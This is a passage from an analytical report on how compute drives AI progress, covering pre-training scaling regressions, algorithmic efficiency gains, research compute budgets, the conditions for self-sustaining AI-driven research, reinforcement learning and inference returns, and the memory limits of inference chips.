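We can't tell from the study which leading company is the most efficient, because its estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have standard errors nearly as large as the estimates themselves.

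### One hardware doubling in benchmark points

Doubling compute raises log₁₀(compute) by 0.301, so by this regression it raises the log-odds by 0.79 × 0.301 = 0.24. A model that scores 50% has log-odds of 0, and one doubling raises them to 0.24, which corresponds to a score of 1/(1 + e^(−0.24)), or about 56%.

Two years of progress in chip speed would also double the training compute of a developer that kept the same number of chips and training time. Over the same two years, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 25-fold.

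| Starting score | After 2× compute | After 10× | After 25× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | 96% |

Faster chips alone would thus have produced a modest improvement. The gain also depends on the starting score. In the table, the same 25-fold increase adds 25 points to a middling score but only 6 to a score of 90%.

The 56% figure has a 95% range of about 53% to 59%, based on the slope's standard error of 0.19. Among major developers' models, the slope was 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. With the lower slope, one doubling would raise a score of 50% to only about 53.5%. That figure is probably more relevant to a frontier developer, though it is based on just 61 models.

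### How much weight the estimate can bear

Mertens and colleagues analyzed models that companies chose to build, so their study is observational. If a company saved its best data and methods for its largest models, the regression would attribute some of the resulting improvement to compute. Developer effects account for a company's lasting advantages, but not for those that grew along with its compute. The study also calculates compute from parameters and tokens, so training a model on more text automatically raises its measured compute.

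The 809 models also provide less independent information than their number suggests, because many are modified versions of the same base model, and most were assigned the token count of the base model they were built on.

The least reliable numbers are those for closed models, whose developers don't publish their compute. For GPT-4.5, the study uses an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai that works out to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^26, about 19 times lower. Using Epoch AI's estimate, frontier compute grew about 260-fold between the two models, rather than 5,000-fold as in the study. If the slope stayed the same, compute would then account for 1.9 of the 2.5 points of log-odds, or about three quarters.

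Using the lower slope for large models as well reduces the share to a little under half. That is probably too low, because overestimating the compute of closed models would make the slope too low. Still, the 80–90% result is near the top of the plausible range.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimates from LifeArchitect.ai and again found that compute was the main driver. The best late model in that version is DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%, but their breakdown of its lead over Llama 2 70B contains an error. The listed contributions add up to 1.2 and the stated total is 2.5, while the difference calculated from the two scores is 1.8. Compute contributed 1.5, most of the 1.8 difference, but its exact share isn't reliable until the other contributions are corrected.

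Results were similar on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, where compute explained 75% of performance at the frontier in the first period and 73% in the last. Shared efficiency progress had a larger effect, equivalent to 11 times the compute, compared with 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro.

The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues included them, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, before reasoning models became dominant at the frontier, and no one seems to have independently replicated the study yet.

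### The dispute over diminishing returns

On its dashboard, Epoch AI attributes AI progress to more compute, power and data, and writes that "the story is dominated by scale." Mertens and colleagues agree that scale dominates at the frontier, and conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead there without better access to compute. If compute grows more slowly, they expect frontier progress to slow too, perhaps significantly.

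Critics often answer that pre-training has diminishing returns. The scaling law itself predicts this, in that each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. The disagreement is about whether large models now gain less than the law predicts, and whether developers get more from spending on data and post-training instead.

GPT-4.5 scored well below what the regression predicts for its compute, but if Epoch AI's lower estimate of that compute is right, about 1.0 of the 1.3 points of log-odds attributed to model-specific effects disappears. The lower slope for large models is better evidence that they are falling short. It is less than half the slope for smaller models, and the gap is more than twice its standard error. Errors in the estimated compute of closed models could still explain part of the gap, because random errors in an input flatten the estimated slope.

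The case for spending outside pre-training is stronger. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because improved post-training gave a better return on its spending. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This comparison doesn't hold pre-training compute constant, so it doesn't show whether the returns to pre-training have fallen. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can substantially change a model's scores even when pre-training compute stays the same.

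Pre-training remains valuable even as post-training improves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower pre-training loss did better after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. This relationship became more consistent with more reinforcement learning. The models were small, but if the same holds at the frontier, the two kinds of training complement each other and a developer will eventually want more of both.

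Data could limit pre-training more severely than the scaling law suggests, because the law assumes that new text is always available. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would need about 40 trillion tokens. A run with 100 times the compute would need ten times as much text. Developers could repeat text, but *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that this can make training less efficient, in experiments on models with at most 344 million parameters. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think developers may get past a shortage of good text fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world.

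Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to predict how compute will translate into capability. They note that scaling laws have predicted improvements well over a limited range but sometimes fail. If steady gains in capability require compute to keep multiplying, as they did on MMLU-Pro, progress will depend on how long developers can afford the increases.

A study like Mertens and colleagues' would be hard to repeat for 2026 models, because developers publish little about their training compute and scores now also depend on how much compute a model uses while answering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that frontier models improved on all seven benchmarks it studied when given more compute per answer. Two models tested with different compute budgets per answer can therefore score differently for reasons unrelated to their training.

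## How algorithmic progress depends on compute

A scaling law describes how performance changes with compute for a given training method. Training methods also improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same performance. Much of this *algorithmic progress* seems to depend on chips, even though it can look like a substitute for them. Some methods save a lot of compute only in large training runs, and researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods.

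The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the *compute-equivalent gain*. Method B has a gain of f over method A if it matches A's performance with 1/f of the compute. For example, if A needs 10^24 FLOP and B needs 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is 4. "Method" means everything except the amount of compute, including the network design, the training text and the split between parameters and tokens. A run's *effective compute* is its compute multiplied by its method's gain over a reference method.

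The efficiency gain from replacing algorithm A with algorithm B can differ between small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where B with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of A with compute C.

### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fits a statistical model to 231 language models tested on standard collections of text. It adds a time trend to Hoffmann's scaling law, so that each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

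N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at rate a + b and doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years. The preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or growth of 2.7× a year (6.3× to 1.8×).

The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain comes from extending the trend over about nine years from 2014, although later authors usually date it from 2012 to 2023, the period of the whole dataset. The paper calls this extrapolation naive, and its data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold. Over the same nine years, the compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold, which accounts for just under 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

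Newer estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2 to 6 times a year, which is almost the same as the interval above and so probably isn't independent evidence. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5× a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a combined score from 38 benchmarks and describes its results as "higher, but broadly consistent with prior work". The highest figure in the review *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is 10× a year, from a 2026 essay by Epoch AI's Anson Ho.

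The estimates differ partly because the 2.7× figure covers only pre-training, while the 3.5× and 10× figures also include gains from post-training. The newest estimates use the weakest data, because developers have published little about their training compute since 2024.

The effects of newer methods and larger scale are also hard to separate in any estimate from historical models, because the runs with the newest methods were usually the largest. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the 22,000-fold gain by about a factor of ten. Over nine years, that would lower the yearly rate from 3.0× to about 2.4×.

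### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues measured more directly how much compute each of the field's main innovations saved, by training models with and without them. They started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version.

| Modern component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after | keeps the numbers in a stable range | 1.87× |
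| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | adjusts the weights | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | represents word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | non-linear function within layers | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | sets the size of weight adjustments over time | under 1.05× |

Together, the innovations tested, including the Transformer itself, reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the recurrent design that preceded it, but multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold reduction. Four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 gave a combined gain of 1.33-fold, but the same method predicts 3.55-fold.

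Gundlach and colleagues suspect that old components work worse in a modern network than in the one they were designed for. If so, swapping one modern component at a time for its older version would exaggerate the modern component's value. But the size of the shortfall depends on the method of comparison. With individual training curves instead of fitted trends, the four changes gave 2.7×, much closer to the prediction.

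Some innovations are hard to test in small models, so the team took estimates from other research: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, up to 3× for better data and about 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these together and then by 7.9 gives 76×, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Gains that grow with scale

The missing gain could come from methods that save more compute in larger runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute, with an irreducible loss of 1.9:

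LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. The Transformer's gain, meaning how many times more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss, is therefore proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's training compute. Every tenfold increase in C makes the gain 1.9 times as large. The gain is 7.9× for an LSTM trained with about 10^16 FLOP, 29× at about 10^18 FLOP and 77× at the typical scale of 2017.

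The gains from most other changes don't grow with compute like this. A Transformer with the four older components has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and the choice between AdamW and plain gradient descent hardly affects the exponent. The one other exception is the move from Kaplan's way of splitting compute between parameters and training text to Hoffmann's. The two splits are about equally good at the scale Kaplan studied, but the gain from Hoffmann's grows in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from Hoffmann's formula instead of training models.

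Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gives the following breakdown:

| Source of gain | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the difference could come from better data, better tokenization, many small innovations, or errors in their exponents.

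If the reconstruction is right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from using two ideas at ever larger scale. Developers with small compute budgets would have gained far less. At 10^16 FLOP, the algorithmic gain over the whole period may have been only about 20×. By comparison, chips that double in speed every two years become 32 times faster in a decade.

The measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the reference method. In a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant twofold gain over ordinary Transformers. A high measured rate therefore doesn't guarantee that next year's method will be better than this year's.

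The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and, by the 6ND formula, used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 figure is about 65,000 times higher. If the difference between the two exponents is off by 25% in either direction, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even if the curve still passes through the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all of these cases, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of the total. But researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so LSTMs might scale better with better tuning than they did here.

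Other evidence fits the reconstruction poorly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the Transformer's gain at 6.6× for runs of 10^22 FLOP, with a 95% interval of 3.2× to 28×. But its model assumes that the Transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it would miss most of an advantage that grows with scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so this gain of about 2.5× a year can't come from replacing LSTMs. Some of it may come from software that uses chips more efficiently, which reduces training time but not FLOP.

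### Experiments need chips too

Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a new method will work, so they train models to find out. Small tests can mislead them if one method's advantage over another grows with scale, as happened with Kaplan's split of compute between parameters and training text.

Companies' budgets give a rough idea of how much compute this kind of work takes. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents shown to investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the last cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, and so estimated that the research compute used in 2024 cost $2 billion and that all research and development compute cost $5 billion.

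Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind OpenAI's released models. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of around $400 million. All the final runs together made up only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax.

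The remaining 90% at OpenAI is an upper limit on the share spent on experiments with new methods, because it also includes generating training text and training unreleased models. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so they probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. The split may have changed since 2024, as OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

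These budgets show that OpenAI values experiments, but they don't show how much slower progress would be with fewer chips. Whitfill and colleagues describe one possibility with a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. The rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which gives:

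growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithmic progress eventually slows by half. This follows from the assumption that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly for simplicity and didn't test it directly.

### Could AI-run research do without more chips?

Algorithmic progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may learn to do relatively early. Citing work by Tom Davidson, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that automating this work could make algorithmic progress even faster than it is today. Better methods would produce more capable AI systems on the same chips, and those systems would find still better methods. Some researchers call a runaway version of this loop a software intelligence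 explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate when such a loop would keep accelerating without more chips or people. The condition is:

r × s × k > 1

Here r is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, s is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and k is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.72).

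They set r to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3× a year. They set k to 6.5 because ECI scores rise 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. With these values, the loop would accelerate if s exceeded 1/6.5, meaning that each ECI point raised research effort by more than about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using Claude, which is a gain of (ln 4)/16, or about 9%, per point. Productivity would have had to increase almost 12-fold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also believe that the gain per point has been rising.

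The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is itself in dispute. With the other values unchanged, the estimates above give very different results:

| Algorithmic progress | r | Required gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× a year (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3× a year | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× a year (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× a year (Anson Ho) | 2.10 | 7% |

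At 10× a year, the reported 9% would already be enough. But research inputs may have grown faster than 3× recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Given these uncertainties, the calculation can't rule out that a self-sustaining acceleration is happening now or will happen soon.

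Sceptics reply that AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues attribute versions of this argument to Ho and Whitfill at Epoch AI and to Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If developers spend their money efficiently, this means that 1% more researchers would raise research effort by about a third of a percent. At that rate, ten times as many researchers with the same chips would raise research effort only by a factor of 10^(1/3), or 2.2. If extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all, the gain would be smaller and would eventually stop.

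Nobody knows how well researchers can make up for running fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. A better test would be to randomly vary how much staff and compute teams inside an AI company get, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

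AI could also learn more per experiment by choosing better experiments. In a comparison Anthropic published, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

Gundlach and colleagues' results seem to support the sceptics, because new methods that help only in large runs are of little use without more compute. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found such methods because they expected to have more chips every year and looked for ways to use them. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

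Early tests of AI-run research suggest that easy gains run out quickly. The research organisation METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human work cost an estimated $2,500 per 1% speedup, and its returns declined much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may do better.

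Progress could also stall if AI improves only part of the training process. Suppose two necessary steps each use half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55% of the original, a 1.8× efficiency gain, and no further improvement to that step can bring the gain above 2×.

Even forecasters who expect automated research to speed up AI development assume that experiments will use a large share of compute. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, the leading company uses 35% of its compute for research experiments and only 5–10% to run its AI researchers.

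## Reinforcement learning and inference: compute used beyond pre-training

Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training and into inference, where a model can work longer on each answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called reinforcement learning "a new focus of scaling", according to the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative). Reinforcement learning and inference both consist largely of generating text one token at a time, and a chip's speed at this often depends more on its memory than on its peak FLOP/s.

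### How reinforcement learning uses compute

Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply to tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. In a common version, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often thousands of tokens long. Some randomness in the choice of tokens makes the attempts differ.
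2. A checking program marks each attempt right or wrong.
3. The training software compares each attempt's mark with the average for the same problem.
4. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.

If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from it, because no attempt is better than the average. With 16 attempts, all of them fail 85% of the time if each has a 1% chance of success, and 19% of the time if each has a 10% chance. Hard tasks therefore waste a lot of compute until the model starts to solve them, and a better pre-trained model gets past this stage sooner.

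For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes the usual 6N. Generation is therefore only a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every attempt. But it usually takes most of the chips' time, because chips run much further below their peak speed when generating text. If they ran at 5% of peak while generating and 40% while training, for example, generation would take 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning also yields little information for the compute it uses. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is marked only once, as right or wrong, whereas pre-training compares the model's prediction with real text at every token.

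### Spending more compute on each answer

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes at least 20 times as much compute as generating a 500-token answer. The ratio is somewhat higher than 20 because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

A model can also make several attempts in parallel. If each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

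1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 44 attempts give 99%. In practice the gains are smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes. Something also has to pick out the correct attempt, such as a set of tests for code. Without a checker, software can choose the most common answer, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Parallel attempts take about as long as a single one, while longer reasoning makes the user wait.

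### Ord's argument about returns

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord analyzed benchmark data for OpenAI's reasoning models. He concluded that increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold typically improves performance as much as increasing inference compute 100-fold.

The reinforcement learning figure comes from OpenAI's charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. In the o1 chart, a 100-fold increase in compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, according to *How well does RL scale*, a web version of Ord's analysis. A later chart of o1 and its successor, o3, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord's rule of thumb is that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much compute.

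These results can be put on the same scale as Mertens and colleagues' estimate for pre-training by assuming that log-odds rise by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Kind of compute | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% | Score after one doubling, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (Ord) | 100× | 60% |
| Reinforcement learning (Ord) | 10,000× | 55% |
| Pre-training (Mertens and colleagues, MMLU-Pro) | about 3,200× | 56% |

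On this rough comparison, reinforcement learning scales poorly next to inference but about as well as pre-training. The benchmarks differ, though, and scores rise more steeply with compute when a test's questions are all about equally hard.

Ord argues that developers could make such large increases only because they started from a very low base. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a 100-fold increase makes the two equal and only roughly doubles the total. Another 100-fold increase makes the total about 50 times larger. Ord therefore expects most future gains from this approach to require more reasoning tokens, which developers must pay for every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for training once.

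Epoch AI agrees with part of this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. For tasks a model can already solve with enough inference compute, adding more inference compute often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks it couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, and comparing scores on one benchmark can miss this. Epoch AI also thinks that the data is limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

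Its other objection is that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of answering graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark at a fixed accuracy falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs 100 times too much today would become affordable in less than two years. Chips contribute only about a sixth of this fall on a logarithmic scale, as their price-performance has grown 1.49× a year.

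The objection is convincing for capabilities that models already have. It applies less to a developer that wants to stay at the frontier, because each new level of capability is expensive when it first appears. The estimate covers only one benchmark, so costs may fall more slowly for long agentic tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index since reasoning models

According to Epoch AI, growth in its Capabilities Index sped up in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The faster rate is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The highest score for a non-reasoning model rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 138 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. For reasoning models, it rose from 137 for o1-mini to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September.

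Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a closer comparison because they share the same pre-trained model. DeepSeek released the reasoning model, R1, less than a month after V3. R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1. At the rate non-reasoning models improve, that 6.6-point gain would take more than a year. Some of it comes from R1's much longer answers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether AI progress has really sped up. It fits eight kinds of curve to early results and checks how well each predicts later ones. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, on three of four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete half the time), and an index of maths benchmarks. On these measures, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as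 fast as the others.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and have no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on this kind of setting. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

We can't tell from these trends how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer answers, because developers introduced both within a few months of each other. The gains may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover maths and programming, where software can check the answers, and progress may have been slower on tasks harder to mark.

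### Why generating text depends on memory

To generate a token, a chip has to read all the model's active weights from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 GB, which fits on one H100. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's memory at 80 GB, its bandwidth at 3.35 TB/s and its peak 8-bit speed at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Reading the weights takes 70 GB / 3.35 TB/s, or 21 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 48 tokens a second. Each token takes 2 × 70 billion operations, so at that rate the chip does 6.7 trillion operations a second, which is 0.3% of its peak, and doubling its arithmetic speed wouldn't make the model any faster.

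Batching makes better use of the chip by generating one token for each of many users at the same time, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. The arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds per user, so about 295 users can share one 21-millisecond read before arithmetic becomes the limit. In theory, the chip could then produce about 14,100 tokens a second in total, and each user would still get 48 tokens a second.

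In practice, the chip runs out of memory long before that. Attention needs stored numbers for every token of context, known as the *KV cache*. A model with the proportions of Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 164 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, or 1.3 GB for a user with 8,000 tokens of context. The H100 has 10 GB left after loading the weights, which is enough for seven such users. The chip also has to read their caches at every step.

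| Chip | Context per user | Users | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | negligible | 1 | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| H100 | negligible | 295 | 48 | 14,100 | 100% |
| H100 | 1,000 tokens | 61 | 42 | 2,550 | 18% |
| H100 | 8,000 tokens | 7 | 42 | 300 | 2% |
| H200 | 8,000 tokens | 54 | 34 | 1,840 | 13% |

The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it with more memory (141 GB) and higher bandwidth (4.8 TB/s). For users with 8,000 tokens of context, it produces six times as many tokens as the H100. An operator could narrow the gap by splitting the model across two H100s, which would leave 90 GB for caches. With perfect links, each H100 would then produce about 1,400 tokens a second.

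A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, unlike those of an answer, so the speed of this stage, called *prefill*, depends mostly on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models both prefill and answer generation for a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Software can overlap one batch's prefill with the generation of answers for another, which keeps both the memory and the arithmetic units busy. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, total output stops rising at about 870 users per rack. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at only about 130 users, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

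Real systems don't reach these theoretical speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs, it found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth.

Operators also have to choose between total output and the speed each user sees. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that a GPU produces the most tokens when it serves many users at once. Very fast responses require small batches, which leave most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI and other laboratories are therefore evaluating specialised systems from Cerebras and Nvidia's Groq line for serving very fast responses.

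### The Inference Performance Index

AI agents need especially large amounts of memory. A coding agent may read files, run tests and revise its work over many steps, and the model needs the whole history at each step. The software usually keeps this history in the KV cache, which avoids repeating most of the prefill arithmetic but takes up a lot of memory. SemiAnalysis notes that operators have to move some of these caches to slower memory and send them between machines.

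Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a measure for this kind of work, the Inference Performance Index, which Jason Li introduced in November 2026. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the results. The index accounts for arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, links between chips, and support for short number formats. Epoch AI combined the scores with its chip sales data to estimate the capacity of all AI chips sold to date.

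Agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supplied 73% of the agentic capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the peak compute. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 can do eight times as much agentic work as an H200. Its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times the H200's, judging by the closely related B200.

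The index describes what the hardware could do with mature software, and actual performance can be well below that. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput. The shortfall wouldn't affect the growth rate if it were the same for all chips, but if it is larger for newer chips, the 4.6-fold figure is too high. Software can also improve quickly. According to The Decoder, Nvidia claims that within six months, software updates alone made the GB300 2.7 times as fast at running DeepSeek-R1.

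Another benchmark, from the company Artificial Analysis, measures agents directly. It replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Nvidia says a GB300 system serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 in this test. Epoch AI's eightfold gain per chip would be only about fourfold per watt of rated power, since the GB300 has twice the H200's power rating. Nvidia's figure doesn't contradict the index, because it covers one model at one speed target, with an average context of about 27,000 tokens.

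### What this means for a two-year doubling

A doubling of FLOP/s every two years reasonably measures progress for pre-training, because the speed of large matrix products depends mostly on arithmetic speed. It greatly understated progress for agents in 2025 and 2026, when each unit of peak compute became about 1.8 times as productive in a year. Reinforcement learning probably benefited too, since generating attempts is also inference, but the gain depends on how long the attempts are and how well the software batches them.

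That pace is unlikely to last. Epoch AI expects the next step, from Nvidia's GB300 to its VR200, to bring a gain of about 2.2-fold per chip, compared with eightfold for the previous step. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* also reports that the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. The total can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if additions to it grow only 3.3-fold.

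A trend in FLOP/s could also have overstated progress. Memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years from 2010 to 2023, so generating text for a single user would have improved more slowly than FLOP/s.

### Serving customers and training on the same chips

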